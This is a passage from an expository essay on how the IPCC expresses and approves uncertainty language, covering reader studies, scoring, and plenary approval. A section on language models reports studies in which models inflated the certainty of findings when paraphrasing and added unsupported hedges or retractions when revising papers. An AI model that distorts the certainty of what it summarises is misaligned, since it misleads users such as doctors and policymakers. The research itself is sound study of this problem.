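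In the Summary for Policymakers, 59% of the confidence terms were medium or lower, and 58% of the likelihood terms were "likely" or "unlikely". The average ranks were 3.3 for confidence and 3.5 for likelihood, similar to those in the chapters. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues call this tone "remarkably conservative" given how strongly climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet.

Their figures don't establish that, and the researchers themselves give some of the reasons. The count leaves out statements of fact, which are the most certain findings, and gives every claim the same weight. For example, the 2013 summary states as a fact that the balance of energy entering and leaving the climate system has shifted towards warming, then rates the contributions of ten causes. Four of the ratings are high or very high and six are medium or low. The count includes these ten ratings, which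 average out near the middle, but omits the fact that the causes contribute to. Above all, an average rank can't show whether authors are too cautious, because "medium" is the right rating for most details of the climate if scientists are only moderately sure about them.

Herrando-Pérez and colleagues have a better case when they criticise how the IPCC's headings relate to the details below them. Only 10 of the 19 boxed headings in the 2013 summary contained a certainty term, and the IPCC didn't explain how the ratings below a heading supported it. Opponents of climate policy could then pick out one weakly supported detail and present it as a reason to doubt the whole. The researchers suggest giving established facts their own label at the top of the scale.

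The IPCC's three special reports of 2018 and 2019, on 1.5°C of warming, on land, and on the ocean and frozen regions, show how much a count of certainty terms depends on what authors choose to include. The summaries of the 2007 reports averaged 4.3 certainty terms a page, while the land and ocean summaries had about 11. Confidence levels made up 79% of the terms in the 1.5°C summary, 94% in the land summary and 98.5% in the ocean summary. Ratings of evidence and agreement almost disappeared from the summaries, although the chapters still used them. Low-confidence findings were fairly common in the ocean report's chapters but rare in its summary.

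In interviews, scientists who wrote the land and ocean reports explained that summaries have little space, and that governments can fairly ask why they are being told something the writers have little confidence in. They also described less deliberate habits. Some teams wrote their text first and added the certainty terms later. One team could have treated its projections of glacier loss statistically, but chose "medium confidence" because the models were simple, and a member admitted that the team hadn't done this consistently. Another author wondered where "very high confidence" ends and established fact begins.

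The heavy use of confidence levels burdens readers. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* objects that "medium confidence" at the end of a general statement seems to add little beyond "it is our best judgment that".

### The Himalayan glaciers

In its 2007 chapter on Asia, Working Group II described the likelihood that the Himalayan glaciers would vanish by 2035 as "very high" if warming continued at the current rate. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues treat the phrase as equivalent to "very likely", or 90–100%, though it combines "likelihood" from one IPCC scale with "very high" from the other. The date was wrong by about three centuries. Working Group II had taken it from a report by the conservation organisation WWF, not from research on glaciers. In January 2010 the IPCC acknowledged that the estimate was poorly substantiated.

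The IPCC's definitions could not have prevented this error, because a team that trusts a bad source will express its mistake in the approved terms. Checking the source would have caught it. In its 2010 review of the IPCC, the InterAcademy Council found that the authors had not sufficiently considered some of the reviewers' comments on the passage.

The Council also complained more generally that Working Group II, in its 2007 summary, had expressed high confidence in some statements with little evidence and in others too vague to refute easily. An invented example of a vague statement is "climate change could reduce harvests in some countries". A single bad harvest would confirm it, so "high confidence" is accurate but gives a farmer or a minister almost no information.

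### Do the terms lean towards caution?

The glacier claim exaggerated a danger, but many critics believe that the IPCC usually errs by understating dangers, and their main example is sea level. In 2007 Working Group I projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, because the authors thought that existing research gave no basis for a number. The report disclosed the omission, but a planner who copied only the range would lose the caveat.

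Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues argued in *Science* that year that the search for consensus had drawn attention to what experts could agree on, and away from outcomes that might do the most harm. They wanted the IPCC to use formal surveys to show where experts differ. *Characterizing uncertainty in expert assessments* (O'Reilly, Brysse and colleagues, 2011) compared how experts assessed the West Antarctic ice sheet and the ozone layer. In both cases, experts handled uncertain numbers inside a model better than doubts about whether the model had the right structure.

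In 2013, Keynyn Brysse and colleagues generalised this, claiming that climate scientists tend to "err on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint and scepticism, so they hesitate more over an alarming result than over a dull one. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues add political pressure as a cause. The IPCC's opponents punish any overstatement, as the glacier affair showed, while an understatement does the authors little harm. Authors therefore guard more carefully against false alarms than against missed dangers.

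This is plausible, but much of the evidence for it is indirect. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues cite a 2017 paper that put warming rates at the end of this century about 15% above the IPCC's estimates, and a 2014 paper that put the lower end of the likely range for sea-level rise more than 10 centimetres higher. Both papers compare one forecast with another, so they would show that the IPCC was too cautious only if the higher forecasts turned out to be right.

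*Clarity on uncertainty* also describes the opposite criticism, which Stephen Schwartz of Brookhaven National Laboratory and his co-authors made in 2007. They argued that climate models hadn't allowed for the full uncertainty about aerosols and some other influences on temperature, and so made the projections look more certain than they were. Both criticisms could be correct. A report can be too cautious about sea level, giving a range that is too low because it omits a process, and also overconfident about temperature, giving a range that is too narrow because the models share an assumption.

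IPCC authors have since given more attention to extreme outcomes, as the 2010 guidance by Mastrandrea and colleagues encouraged. In 2013 Working Group I stated that only the collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet that rest on the sea floor could push sea level far above the likely range this century. It had medium confidence that the extra rise would be no more than several tenths of a metre. In 2021 the group put the likely rise by 2100 under very high emissions at 0.63 to 1.01 metres, but added that it couldn't rule out a rise approaching 2 metres. It gave this outcome low confidence and no likelihood term, because scientists understand the behaviour of ice sheets too poorly to assign it a probability.

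This is clearly better than leaving the process out of the range, because an engineer designing a flood barrier now has a number for the bad case, even though nobody can say how probable it is. A summary that dropped every low-confidence finding would be dangerous, since the engineer may need this one more than any other.

### Can anyone score the statements?

Whether the IPCC is too cautious or too bold is ultimately a question about its track record. The usual measure for probability forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared distance between each stated probability and what happened:

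$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2.$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability given to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

The score rewards honesty. If a forecaster really believes that an event has probability $q$ but announces $p$, the score they should expect is

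$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2,$$

which is lowest when $p = q$. Shading the announcement up for drama or down for safety makes the expected score worse.

It also rewards forecasters for distinguishing between cases, which calibration alone does not. The forecaster in the rainy town, who announced a 70% chance of rain every morning, would score 0.21. Suppose a rival announces 95% on half the days and 45% on the other half, and it rains as often as stated on each kind of day. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but the rival scores about 0.15.

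This scoring method is awkward to apply to the IPCC because "likely" covers everything from 66% to 100%. A "likely" event that happens scores anywhere between 0 and 0.12, and one that fails to happen scores between 0.44 and 1. A scorer has to pick a number inside the range, and the choice may determine whether the IPCC scores well. Counting how many "likely" findings came true avoids that choice but is a weak test, because any share from 66% to 100% would pass.

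Many of the findings also can't be checked soon, or at all. Projections for 2100 can't be checked until then, and most of them depend on an emissions scenario that the world may not follow. Findings about the causes of past warming can be confirmed only by further research, not by a later event.

Confidence levels are even harder to score, because the 2010 guidance removed the numbers that a scorer could have used. Nearly every calibrated term in the 2019 summary on the ocean and frozen regions is a confidence level, so almost none of the summary can be scored with the formula.

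Researchers can check the numerical projections. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with the temperatures that followed. Several came from IPCC reports. Ten of the 17 were consistent with the observed warming. Some of the others were wrong because they were based on mistaken estimates of future emissions, which depend more on economics and politics than on the climate. After the researchers corrected for this, 14 of the 17 were consistent. The IPCC's 1990 projection was too warm, largely because greenhouse gas concentrations rose more slowly than the IPCC had assumed.

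This is good evidence that climate models get global temperature roughly right, and it does not support the idea that the IPCC underestimates everything. It is much weaker evidence about the IPCC's calibrated language, because all 17 projections concern the same quantity and so are closer to one test than to seventeen. They also leave out ice sheets, rainfall and harvests, where authors have less evidence and rely more on judgement. To build a track record for that judgement, a panel would have to publish some numerical probabilities for events due within a few years, then report what happened.

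## How do readers understand the terms?

Kent's opponents predicted that readers would keep interpreting words like "probable" by feel, even if they had a glossary. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested this with the IPCC's own wording. In the study, 223 paid volunteers from the University of Illinois community, 60% of them students, read 13 sentences based on the 2007 report. One sentence called it "very likely" that heat waves and heavy rain would keep becoming more frequent. For each sentence, the volunteers used a slider to mark the probability they thought the IPCC meant, along with the lowest and highest values it could have meant. Some volunteers saw only the sentences, some could open the IPCC's table of definitions, and the rest saw a numerical range printed beside each term.

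Access to the table made little difference. Of the volunteers' ranges for the four main terms, 6% fell wholly inside the official ones without the table and 13.5% did with it. This is a strict test, because someone who took "very likely" to mean 88–97% would fail it. The volunteers' best estimates were closer to the official ranges for some terms. Among those who had no numbers in the text, the median was 86% for "very likely", a little below the official minimum of 90%, and 67% for "likely", just inside the range. Their estimates for the negative terms were less accurate. The median was 33% for both "unlikely", which put it at the edge of the official range, and "very unlikely", which officially means less than 10%.

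Individual answers varied widely around the medians. In a sentence about past temperatures in the Northern Hemisphere, a quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Among volunteers whose text didn't include numbers, 64% put at least some of the terms in the wrong order.

The wording of some test sentences may have made the negative terms seem harder to understand than they are. To have enough sentences of each kind, the researchers rewrote four of them, replacing "likely" with "unlikely" and reversing the claim. Volunteers then had to interpret double negatives, such as a statement that it is "very unlikely" that heat waves will *not* become more frequent. Anyone who lost track of the double negative and gave the chance of more heat waves would have answered 90% instead of 10%. But Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used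 the same term, so the double negatives probably explain only part of the problem.

### The same test in 17 languages

A sample from one American university can't show how the rest of the world reads the IPCC. Budescu's group therefore repeated the test with 25 samples in 24 countries, and published the results in 2014. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, a paper for an IPCC meeting in Oslo, puts the number of valid responses at almost 11,000. Participants read eight IPCC sentences in one of 17 languages. The researchers randomly gave them either the official table or a numerical range beside each term, and counted how many best estimates fell inside the official range:

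| Term | Official range | With the table | With numbers beside the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 19% | 37% |
| Likely | above 66% | 38% | 48% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 37% | 43% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 16% | 32% |
| Average | | 27% | 40% |

In every sample, readers who had only the table interpreted the terms as probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, most people put "very likely" at around 70%. That implies about a 30% chance that the finding is wrong, while the IPCC's definition allows at most 10%.

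According to Budescu, the first group had the translation table as well as the words, though Verma, Howgego and Padma, reporting on the study for the news site SciDev.Net, described it as having only the words. On Budescu's account, 27% is how often people matched the official meaning when the definitions were available to them, and people who never look at the table may well do worse. The Illinois experiment is the better guide to what the table adds because it included a group without definitions.

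Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) concluded from this series of studies that the IPCC's language "sows doubt in the minds of the public". This goes further than the experiments, which measured what people thought the IPCC meant, not whether they believed it. Readers also err in both directions. Those who take "very likely" to mean 70% will underestimate the chance of more heat waves, while those who take "very unlikely" to mean 33% will overestimate the chance that a major ocean current abruptly changes this century. Underestimation matters more for the IPCC's main message, because its strongest findings on warming use the positive terms.

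### Why readers miss the official meaning

The simplest explanation for the pull towards 50% is that the IPCC uses its words more strictly than other people do. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) examined what the same four terms meant in everyday use to about 340 Americans. "Very likely" began at 65% by one method of drawing the boundaries and at 75% by another. A reader who takes "very likely" to mean 80% is therefore using normal English, and has to remember the IPCC's stricter meaning through hundreds of pages.

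Careless answers also explain some of the effect. The official range for "very likely" ends at 100%, so answers outside it can only be too low, which reduces the average. But carelessness wouldn't lead most people in 24 countries to give about the same figure.

#### Negative terms

Psychologists have long suspected that negative wording is harder to interpret. According to the research summary in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026), Michael Smithson and colleagues found that people translate negative phrases into numbers less precisely than positive ones. Bonnie Wintle and colleagues later found that people's readings of negative phrases also match official definitions less often, and suggested that it is harder to judge the chance of something not happening. In the 24-country study, however, the difference was small. With the table, 37% of readings were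 correct for "unlikely" and 38% for "likely". Accuracy was lower for both extreme terms, at 16% for "very unlikely" and 19% for "very likely".

People also don't ordinarily treat opposite terms as exact opposites. By the IPCC's definitions, an outcome that is "likely" to happen is "unlikely" not to happen, so a consistent reader's figures for the two terms should add up to 100%. In a benchmark that Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz compiled from 20 earlier studies, they add up to only 85%. In the Illinois experiment, the median figures for "very likely" and "very unlikely" were 86% and 33%, which add up to 119%. Rewording a finding to describe the opposite outcome can therefore make it seem stronger or weaker, and it is hard to predict which.

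The benchmark also supports Kent's rule of using "possible" only when the evidence doesn't justify giving odds. Mosteller and Youtz found that people broadly agree on what most expressions mean but split into two camps over "possible", one putting it near zero and the other near 50%.

#### What the sentence is about

The event a sentence describes also affects how people read the probability term. *Lost in translation?* (Harris, Corner and colleagues, 2013) cites earlier experiments in which people gave the same expression a higher probability when it referred to a very bad outcome than when it referred to a more neutral one. It also cites evidence that readers consider how common the event is. For example, they may assign a higher probability to a "likely" shower in Manchester than to a "likely" shower in Cairo.

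If scientists consider a disaster "very unlikely", its severity and the pull towards 50% would both make the reader's estimate too high. If they consider it "very likely", severity would raise the estimate and the pull towards 50% would lower it. IPCC reports contain many statements about severe outcomes, so an average over all their sentences may hide large errors in opposite directions.

Vague descriptions of events also make probability terms harder to interpret. The Illinois volunteers gave "likely" a higher probability in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights, cold nights and cold days" than in one about a 4-metre contribution to sea level. The first event is much less precisely defined, though the sentences also differ in other ways. If two people disagree about what counts as a "large abrupt transition" in an ocean current, they may give different probabilities even if they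 agree on what "very unlikely" means. Budescu and colleagues therefore advise authors to define events as precisely as possible and to use probability terms mainly for events they can define.

#### Readers' own beliefs

The researchers asked people what the IPCC meant, but some may have given their own beliefs instead. Budescu told Verma and colleagues that this could explain why most people missed the official range even when it was printed in front of them. Someone who thinks scientists exaggerate climate change may be unable to report 95% for a claim they doubt.

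The evidence is mixed on whether readers' political and environmental views affect how they interpret the terms. The Illinois study found no consistent link between volunteers' interpretations and their views on the environment and the free market. A later survey of a representative sample of Americans found that interpretations varied with ideology and beliefs about climate change. The national survey is probably the better guide, because people around one university are likely to differ less in their politics. In that survey, printing the numbers with the terms helped readers regardless of their ideology.

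#### Translation

The IPCC publishes its reports in six languages, so a translator's choice of words can change how probable readers think a finding is. Harris and colleagues gave the seven main likelihood terms, without sentences or definitions, to 110 first-year psychology students in London and 84 in the Chinese city of Jinan. In the Chinese edition of the 2007 report, the translation of "unlikely" literally meant "impossible". 51% of the Chinese students put its probability at zero, although the IPCC uses "unlikely" for probabilities up to 33%.

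The researchers switched to a better translation for the rest of their analysis, but large differences remained. The median Chinese student took "very likely" to mean 70% and "likely" to mean 50%, although the IPCC uses "likely" for findings it considers at least twice as likely to be true as false. Leaving out "about as likely as not", the Chinese students' estimates were on average 20 percentage points from 50%, and the British students' were 32 points away. Estimates that matched the IPCC's table would average at least 35 points away. Only 37% of the British students and 6% of the Chinese students put all seven terms in the right order.

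Since students at two universities might differ for reasons other than language, the researchers repeated the test with 80 people in London's Hyde Park and 105 in a park in Jinan. The Chinese medians for "very likely" and "likely" were again 70% and 50%. But the gap between the countries was smaller than among the students, and the Chinese participants were right about "very unlikely" more often than the British. Native English speakers can misread the terms too. One woman in the study, thinking aloud, decided to give "exceptionally unlikely" a high number because "exceptionally" sounded so positive.

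#### Confidence levels

The experiments in Illinois and the 24 countries tested only likelihood terms. The main evidence on how readers understand the IPCC's terms therefore does not cover confidence levels, although these far outnumber likelihood terms in the summaries of its 2018 and 2019 special reports.

The same method wouldn't work well for confidence levels. If a reader takes "high confidence" to mean 80%, researchers can't mark the number right or wrong, because the confidence scale no longer has numbers. They can only mark the reader wrong for treating it as a probability at all. That mistake must be easy to make, since even some IPCC authors use the confidence and likelihood scales interchangeably. If authors don't agree on the difference, few readers can be expected to work it out from a summary.

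### Do specialists do better?

The IPCC writes its summaries for governments, so it arguably matters little how students or people in parks understand them. N. H. Ravindranath, who helped draft a summary in 2014, argued roughly this to Verma and colleagues. He thought the existing format was unlikely to change, because policymakers from 195 countries had understood the terms and none had "raised any serious objection".

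This is weak evidence, because people who misread a term don't know that they have misread it, so they have no reason to object. Nobody on Kent's Board objected to "serious possibility" either, although its members disagreed widely about what it meant. Shreekant Gupta, another IPCC author, told the same reporters that the panel should consider the study carefully.

Intelligence analysts use probability terms in their daily work. Ho and colleagues asked 34 Canadian analysts how well each of 11 probabilities, from 0% to 100%, matched eight official phrases, and compared their answers with those of 27 British analysts who had done a similar task. On average, both groups ranked the phrases in the order that the American and British tables of the time implied. The students did worse, but averaging removes individual mistakes, and ranking two terms correctly is much easier than agreeing on their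 numbers. When the researchers redefined the terms to match the analysts' own usage, other analysts understood the new versions better than the official ones, so professional practice evidently hadn't taught them the official meanings.

### How language models interpret the terms

Many people now ask a language model to explain or summarise a report instead of reading it, so the model may interpret the probability terms before any person does. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) found that most models gave higher numbers to expressions that people take to mean more likely, such as "highly likely", than to expressions such as "very unlikely".

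Petridis and colleagues extended the comparison to 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They asked each model ten times what probability, from 0 to 100, each of 11 expressions stood for, and compared the answers with Mosteller and Youtz's benchmark. The models as a group put the expressions in the same order as people did, and their answers matched people's for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave most of the other expressions somewhat higher probabilities than people did. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged 51% for the models and 37% for people.

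The models' figures exceeded people's by about two percentage points more for "unlikely" and "improbable" than for "likely" and "probable". The researchers consider this difference only suggestive, since it was barely significant and disappeared when they asked the models to explain their answers. If it is real, it could mislead patients. For example, if a model calls a side effect "unlikely" when it estimates a 25% chance, a patient who takes the word to mean 20% will be slightly too reassured. But this error is small compared with how much people disagree about what the words mean.

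The researchers also tested whether each model used the words consistently. They gave it a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked in a separate query what number that word stood for. GPT-5.5's answers were within 4.5 points of the original number on average. Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, was off by 27 points, slightly worse than the expected error from always answering 50. The choice of model therefore matters a great deal to anyone using one to convert between probabilities and words.

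These results are about ordinary English, and the prompts did not mention the IPCC. A model that matches everyday usage perfectly would still give the wrong range for the IPCC's "very likely". To answer questions about a climate report, it would need to use the report's own definitions.

Models have a similar problem with prior beliefs. Petridis and colleagues describe earlier work in which Catarina Belem and her co-authors asked models how certain a speaker was, given the speaker's words. The models gave the same expression a higher probability in statements they treated as true than in statements they treated as false. People did this too, but much less.

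### What happens when a model rewrites a finding

A language model can interpret "may" correctly and still leave it out when paraphrasing. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models rewrite sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, then checked whether the rewrites sounded as certain as the originals. One radiology report gave chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for the extra space behind a patient's breastbone, but a model's paraphrase presented it as the cause. A doctor who relied on the paraphrase might start treating the patient for the disease too soon.

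When the researchers asked models for a plain paraphrase of a scientific finding, between 37.5% and 64% of the paraphrases, depending on the model, expressed a different level of certainty from the original. When they asked for a version in the style of *The New York Times*, the figure reached 75% for two models. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. With medical sentences, the changes accumulated over repeated paraphrasing. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of them more certain in its first paraphrase, and by the fifth, 40% were more certain than the original.

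Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, judged which version sounded more certain. The researchers compared its judgements with those of 129 people on 240 pairs of texts. The model agreed with the group's average view more closely than a typical individual did, but the individuals agreed only weakly with one another. The direction of the drift is therefore more convincing than the exact rates, which include slight changes that many readers wouldn't notice.

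Human writers also strengthen claims. Belem and colleagues cite earlier research which found that about 30% of scientific findings were stated more strongly in the media than in the original research. The models adopt a journalistic style, particularly in the news versions, using verbs such as "discovered" in place of more tentative ones.

*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that language models can weaken claims when they revise scientific text. The study gave 12 models 77 paragraphs from computer science papers written before ChatGPT existed, and asked for revisions that would hold up under peer review. In paragraphs analysing results, qualifications that nothing in the text supported rose from 0.04 per 100 words in the originals to 1.3 in GPT-6 Astra's revisions. Across all the paragraphs, that model weakened or narrowed 38% of the original claims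 and retracted 8%, in some cases writing that the results did not establish what the paper had concluded.

Two doctoral students compared GPT-6 Astra's revisions with the full papers and judged that most of the retractions corrected overstated claims. But they judged that most of the added qualifications they checked gave a careful reader no useful information. In a small study, people found the revised paragraphs harder to read and thought the authors sounded less certain, while AI reviewers gave those paragraphs higher scores.

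The instructions given to the models explain much of the difference between the two studies. When Liao and colleagues asked only for polishing, no model, including GPT-6 Astra, added unsupported qualifications. When they asked for a scientifically accurate version, without mentioning reviewers, GPT-6 Astra added about 80% as many as when they asked for one that would hold up under review. A report may therefore become too certain when a user asks for a livelier version, or too hesitant when a user asks for a careful check, and the user won't know how certain the original was without going back to it.

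Even a small change to calibrated language could do harm. If a model replaces the IPCC's "likely" with "probably", the sentence means about the same in ordinary English, but readers can no longer look up the range because "probably" isn't in the IPCC's table. If the model replaces "medium confidence" with "fairly likely", it turns a judgement about the evidence into a probability that the IPCC never gave.

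### Confident wording and trust

Experts often worry that people will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. Research on language models gives some support to the idea that confidence persuades. Belem and colleagues cite studies in which people changed their beliefs more, and relied too heavily on a model, when its answers sounded more confident. Petridis and colleagues describe work by Mark Steyvers and others that found that people overestimate how accurate models are, and that longer explanations make people more confident in an answer even when the answer is no more accurate.

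These experiments show that a source can gain influence by sounding more certain than it is, at least until someone checks its record. An expert body that wants to be believed for decades has more to lose from overstating its certainty than a model answering a single question. The experiments don't show that honestly stating uncertainty damages a person's reputation. If a doctor is only 60% sure of a diagnosis, the patient should rely on it less than on one the doctor is 99% sure of, but can still trust the doctor just as much.

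### Which remedies work, and how well?

Printing the official range beside each term is the best-supported way to help readers understand it. In Illinois, this raised the share of best estimates inside the official range from 47% to 59%, though the comparison group included people without the table. In the 24-country study, it raised the share from 27% to 40%, compared with giving people the table. Readers also distinguished better between the terms, and interpretations in different languages became more alike. In Illinois, the median estimate for "very unlikely" fell from 33% to 17%, which is still above the official limit of 10%.

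Printing the numerical range with each term helps most with the terms readers misunderstand most. In the 24-country study, it roughly doubled the share of correct readings for the two extreme terms, but added only 6 percentage points for "unlikely" and 10 for "likely". It also adds little work for IPCC authors, who already choose a range when they choose a term. Even so, 60% of readers gave an estimate outside the range printed in the sentence, so no format is likely to make every reader follow the definitions.

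Authors could also print a narrower range when the evidence allows it. One group in Illinois saw ranges only 5 or 10 percentage points wide, all within the official ones. Their best estimates were no more accurate than those of people who saw the full official ranges. But when they marked the lowest and highest values that the authors could have meant, 39% of their ranges fell wholly inside the official ones, compared with 22% for people who saw the full ranges. So readers use the width of a printed range to judge how precise a claim is. Budescu suggests keeping the standard range as a default and letting authors narrow it, so that one finding might be "likely (65–75%)" and another "likely (75–85%)".

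Another approach is to change the definitions to suit the readers. Ho and colleagues used the American answers to draw new boundaries in two ways. The first used people's best estimates, and the second used the whole range that people considered acceptable for each term:

| Term | IPCC | New range, from best estimates | New range, from acceptable values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 65–100% | 75–100% |
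| Likely | above 66% | 45–65% | 40–75% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 15–45% | 15–40% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 0–15% | 0–15% |

They then compared the new ranges with how British and Australian participants had interpreted the IPCC's sentences. The IPCC's ranges matched 27% of the British estimates and 25% of the Australian ones. The new ranges matched between 41% and 50%, depending on the country and the method.

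The new ranges match more of readers' answers mainly because their boundaries are where people expect them. Their extra width explains little of the gain. Someone who picked numbers at random between 0 and 100 would match the IPCC's four ranges 22% of the time and either set of new ones 25% of the time. Readers who had the IPCC's definitions available matched them only slightly more often than random guesses would.

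The new definitions have a serious drawback, though. They would let a scientist call an outcome "likely" at 45%, when it is more likely not to happen. They would also make "very likely" cover everything from 65% or 75% up to certainty, and the IPCC would lose a distinction it uses constantly. Ho and colleagues only matched existing answers to new boundaries, which is a reasonable first test but can't show how people would read a report written with the new definitions. Budescu's own example of a better default for "likely", 60–85%, is well above the range that most Americans' answers implied. A compromise like that, with the numbers printed beside the word, seems more sensible than following ordinary usage completely.

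Belem and colleagues found that telling language models to preserve the certainty of the original reduced the changes but did not eliminate them. Setting a model to always choose the most probable next word made the problem worse, mostly by producing more overconfident versions. Numbers in the source text might help here too, because changing "66–100%" creates an error that anyone with the original can spot, while changing "may" to "is" doesn't alter any stated fact.

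## What happens when governments approve a summary line by line?

Before the IPCC publishes a Summary for Policymakers, delegates from its member governments review every sentence, including the certainty terms, until nobody in the room objects. The scientists who drafted the summary are there to defend it. In *Governmental Approval*, De Pryck draws on plenary sessions she observed between 2014 and 2022 and writes that few other international institutions give governments so much control over what they publish. Delegates have good reason to dispute even a single adjective, because the approved sentences are used in ministers' speeches, press coverage and climate negotiations, as *Politics of approval* describes.

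### Acceptance, adoption and approval

In its rules of procedure, the IPCC (2013) distinguishes three levels at which governments can endorse a text:

| Level | Main use | What governments do |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | The full report of a working group | Agree that it is comprehensive, objective and balanced, without discussing each line |
| Adoption | The longer part of the Synthesis Report, which combines the working groups' findings | Endorse it section by section, about a page at a time |
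| Approval | The Summary for Policymakers | Discuss and agree every line |

Governments examine a few dozen pages line by line and endorse the thousands of remaining pages only in general terms. The full report's cover must state that the working group accepted the report but that it was "not approved in detail", and its lead authors remain responsible for the chapters. All governments can attend the working group session that approves the summary. The full Panel must then accept the approved text and may note substantial disagreements, but it can't change the wording.

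The text goes through several reviews before delegates meet. Outside experts comment on the first draft of the report, normally over eight weeks. Governments and experts then comment on the second draft and an early version of the summary, with each government sending one combined set of comments. After the authors revise both, governments comment in writing on the final draft of the summary.

In its 2010 review of the IPCC, the InterAcademy Council recommended that governments provide written comments before the plenary. The Panel replied in *Decisions taken by the Panel at its 32nd Session* (2010) that written comments and comments from the floor were both current practice, so the process needed no revision. Delegates can therefore still raise an objection for the first time in the plenary, when the authors may have only minutes to respond.

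### How a sentence gets through the plenary

An approval session usually lasts a week. The delegates see each sentence on a screen, with proposed edits marked, and the authors answer questions from a podium. If a few delegations remain unhappy with a sentence, the chair may send them into a "huddle", an informal conversation at the back of the room or in a corridor. If many are unhappy, the chair can set up a contact group, a formal parallel meeting that may continue for days. Two delegates, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, lead the group and must stay neutral. The plenary then considers whatever the group has agreed. A sentence is approved when no one else asks to speak about it.

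The authors have modest formal power. By approving a summary, governments affirm that it is consistent with the full report, and the IPCC asks them to check this with the chapters' coordinating lead authors. In practice the authors have more power, De Pryck explains, because a change made without their consent would expose the IPCC to severe criticism. They can also resign. The philosopher John Broome, an author of the 2014 Synthesis Report, recalled that governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice. When the authors threatened to resign, the delegates became "suddenly more cooperative", and the two sides agreed on a text the next day.

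The consistency test protects a summary against exaggeration much better than against dilution. A delegate needs support in the chapter for a probability of at least 90% to change "likely" to "very likely", but needs no new evidence for the opposite change, because every "very likely" outcome is also "likely". The authors can reply that they should use the most informative term under their guidance, but they can't call the weaker sentence or a deletion false.

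In April 2007, governments met in Brussels to approve Working Group II's summary. The draft gave "very high confidence" to the finding that climate change was already affecting many natural systems around the world. Chinese and Saudi delegates wanted "high confidence". Some authors protested, and the plenary settled the dispute by removing the confidence level from the headline finding. A reader who knows the IPCC's conventions could mistake a sentence without one for a statement of fact, so the compromise may have made the finding sound more certain than either side had proposed.

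Under the IPCC's governing principles, no single government can formally block a summary. Delegates must do everything they can to reach consensus, but consensus isn't required. If they can't reach it, a government can have its differing view explained and recorded. Views on the science can go into the document itself, for example in a footnote, and views on policy or procedure can go into the report of the session.

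Delegates seldom record an objection in a footnote, because their governments don't want the summary to name them as objectors. They usually ask for a note in the minutes instead, which far fewer people read. Delegates can also settle a dispute by all agreeing to delete the passage. The summary then doesn't show that anyone disagreed, so a government that wants a sentence removed does better by holding out for deletion than by recording its dissent.

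### What approval changes

To measure the effects of approval, Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, compared the final versions of the eight summaries from the 2007 and 2013–14 assessments with the drafts that governments received for written comment. All eight grew, by 17% to 53%. The average length rose from 5,572 to 7,270 words in the earlier assessment and from 8,309 to 10,518 in the later one. At the later length, a plenary with fifty hours for discussion would have to get through about 210 words an hour.

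For one of the eight, Working Group II's 2014 summary, the researchers also listed every revision and assigned it up to two purposes. They counted 886 revisions. The authors had made 598 of them before the plenary, mostly in response to the written comments, and the plenary added 288. The percentages below are shares of all the purposes assigned at each stage, leaving out a few minor categories:

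| Purpose of the revision | Before the plenary | In the plenary |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 20% | 13% |
| Scientific rigour | 18% | 10% |
| Explanation | 12% | 14% |
| Emphasis and balance | 12% | 17% |
| More complete examples and concepts | 8% | 15% |
| Policy relevance | 6% | 15% |
| Degree of qualification | 5% | 6% |

The last row is probably the closest to calibrated language. Changes to how strongly the authors qualified a statement were a small part of the work at both stages, so the haggling over certainty terms in Brussels was probably not typical of delegates' work. But the count doesn't show whether the changes made the qualifications stronger or weaker, and a single change to a headline finding can matter more than fifty corrections elsewhere.

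These figures also come from people with a stake in the answer. Christopher Field, one of the four researchers, had co-chaired Working Group II and helped steer this summary through the plenary. The team chose it because they knew it best. An outsider classifying the purposes of the revisions might have put some of those under "policy relevance" into a less flattering category. The session was also fairly harmonious.

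For all eight summaries, Mach and colleagues divided the number of words deleted by the number added. The ratio was 0.17 or less for six, but 0.47 for Working Group II's 2007 summary, approved in Brussels, and 0.33 for Working Group III's 2014 summary. Other accounts describe both sessions as unusually tense. The researchers point out that causation could run in either direction, since heavy rewriting before a session leaves delegates with unfamiliar text and may put them in a bad mood.

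Approval made half of the summaries easier to read and half harder, according to a standard formula based on word and sentence length. Most became more cohesive, with clearer links between ideas, which helps readers who aren't experts. Their main weakness compared with professionally edited summaries was abstract, technical vocabulary, which an editor could fix without help from governments.

### Madrid, 1995

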